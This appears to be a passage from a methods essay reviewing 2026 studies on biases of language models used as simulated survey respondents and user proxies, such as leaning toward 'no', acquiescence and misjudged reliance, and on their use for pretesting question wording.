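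Newer models lean toward "no" when asked opposite versions of the same question. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) asked eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 sol, to judge moral stories in six languages. One version of a question asked whether a character's action was wrong, and the other asked whether it was right. All eight models favored "no" in all six languages. The bias, calculated as half the gap between versions, averaged −11 points, compared with about +2 to +8 in the human surveys of Hill and Roberts and their replication. But when the same models chose between two lettered statements, they tended to pick the one that repeated the question's wording. A researcher using these models to compare a yes/no confirmation with a two-way choice would therefore pick up the models' habits, which change with the format the experiment is supposed to test.

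The result also depends on the model. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found some models strongly biased toward "yes" and others toward "no". Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave a balanced personality questionnaire to 56 models. Response bias accounted for 81 to 90 percent of the variation between models, compared with 9 to 16 percent between people. The bias was smaller in the more capable commercial models but didn't disappear.

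Those models were answering as themselves, and a model told to play a particular person could answer differently. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had them fill in the same questionnaires as the employees. On rating scales, 29 of the models acquiesced more than the employees did. The average difference was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, but individual models ranged from half a standard deviation below the employees to one and a quarter above.

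Simulated users are also unreliable about whether people check an AI's answer. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) compared models with 50 people who had read the start of an AI's answer and chosen whether to rely on it or look the answer up. When the AI sounded sure about a college mathematics question, people relied on it 90 percent of the time, Phi 3.5 mini 95 percent and Qwen 2.5 7B 5 percent. The best simulation in a separate test, which used Mistral Small, was off by an average of 22.5 percentage points. Its estimates of how reliance differed between subjects were worse than assuming no difference. Wang and Hu used small or older open models, so newer ones might do better, but a researcher would need human data to know.

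Some of the errors would affect particular predictions in the table. In a Pew Research Center report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Chapekis, Lau, Bestvater and colleagues (2026) found that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. Simulated respondents could therefore make response style seem more important than it is, or suggest that everyone ticks the box. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 models with 451 people on the same tasks and found that the models were more cooperative and pushed back less when something went wrong. If simulated caseworkers behaved the same way, they would probably accept too many planted errors.

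Models can still help researchers test the wording of questions. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses groups of 50 simulated respondents to check whether people from different backgrounds are likely to understand a question as its author intended, before any humans answer it. Researchers could use this method to find out whether "I checked the evidence" might mean opening the payslip to one reader and comparing it with the family's application to another. They could then fix the wording before asking 2,000 caseworkers.
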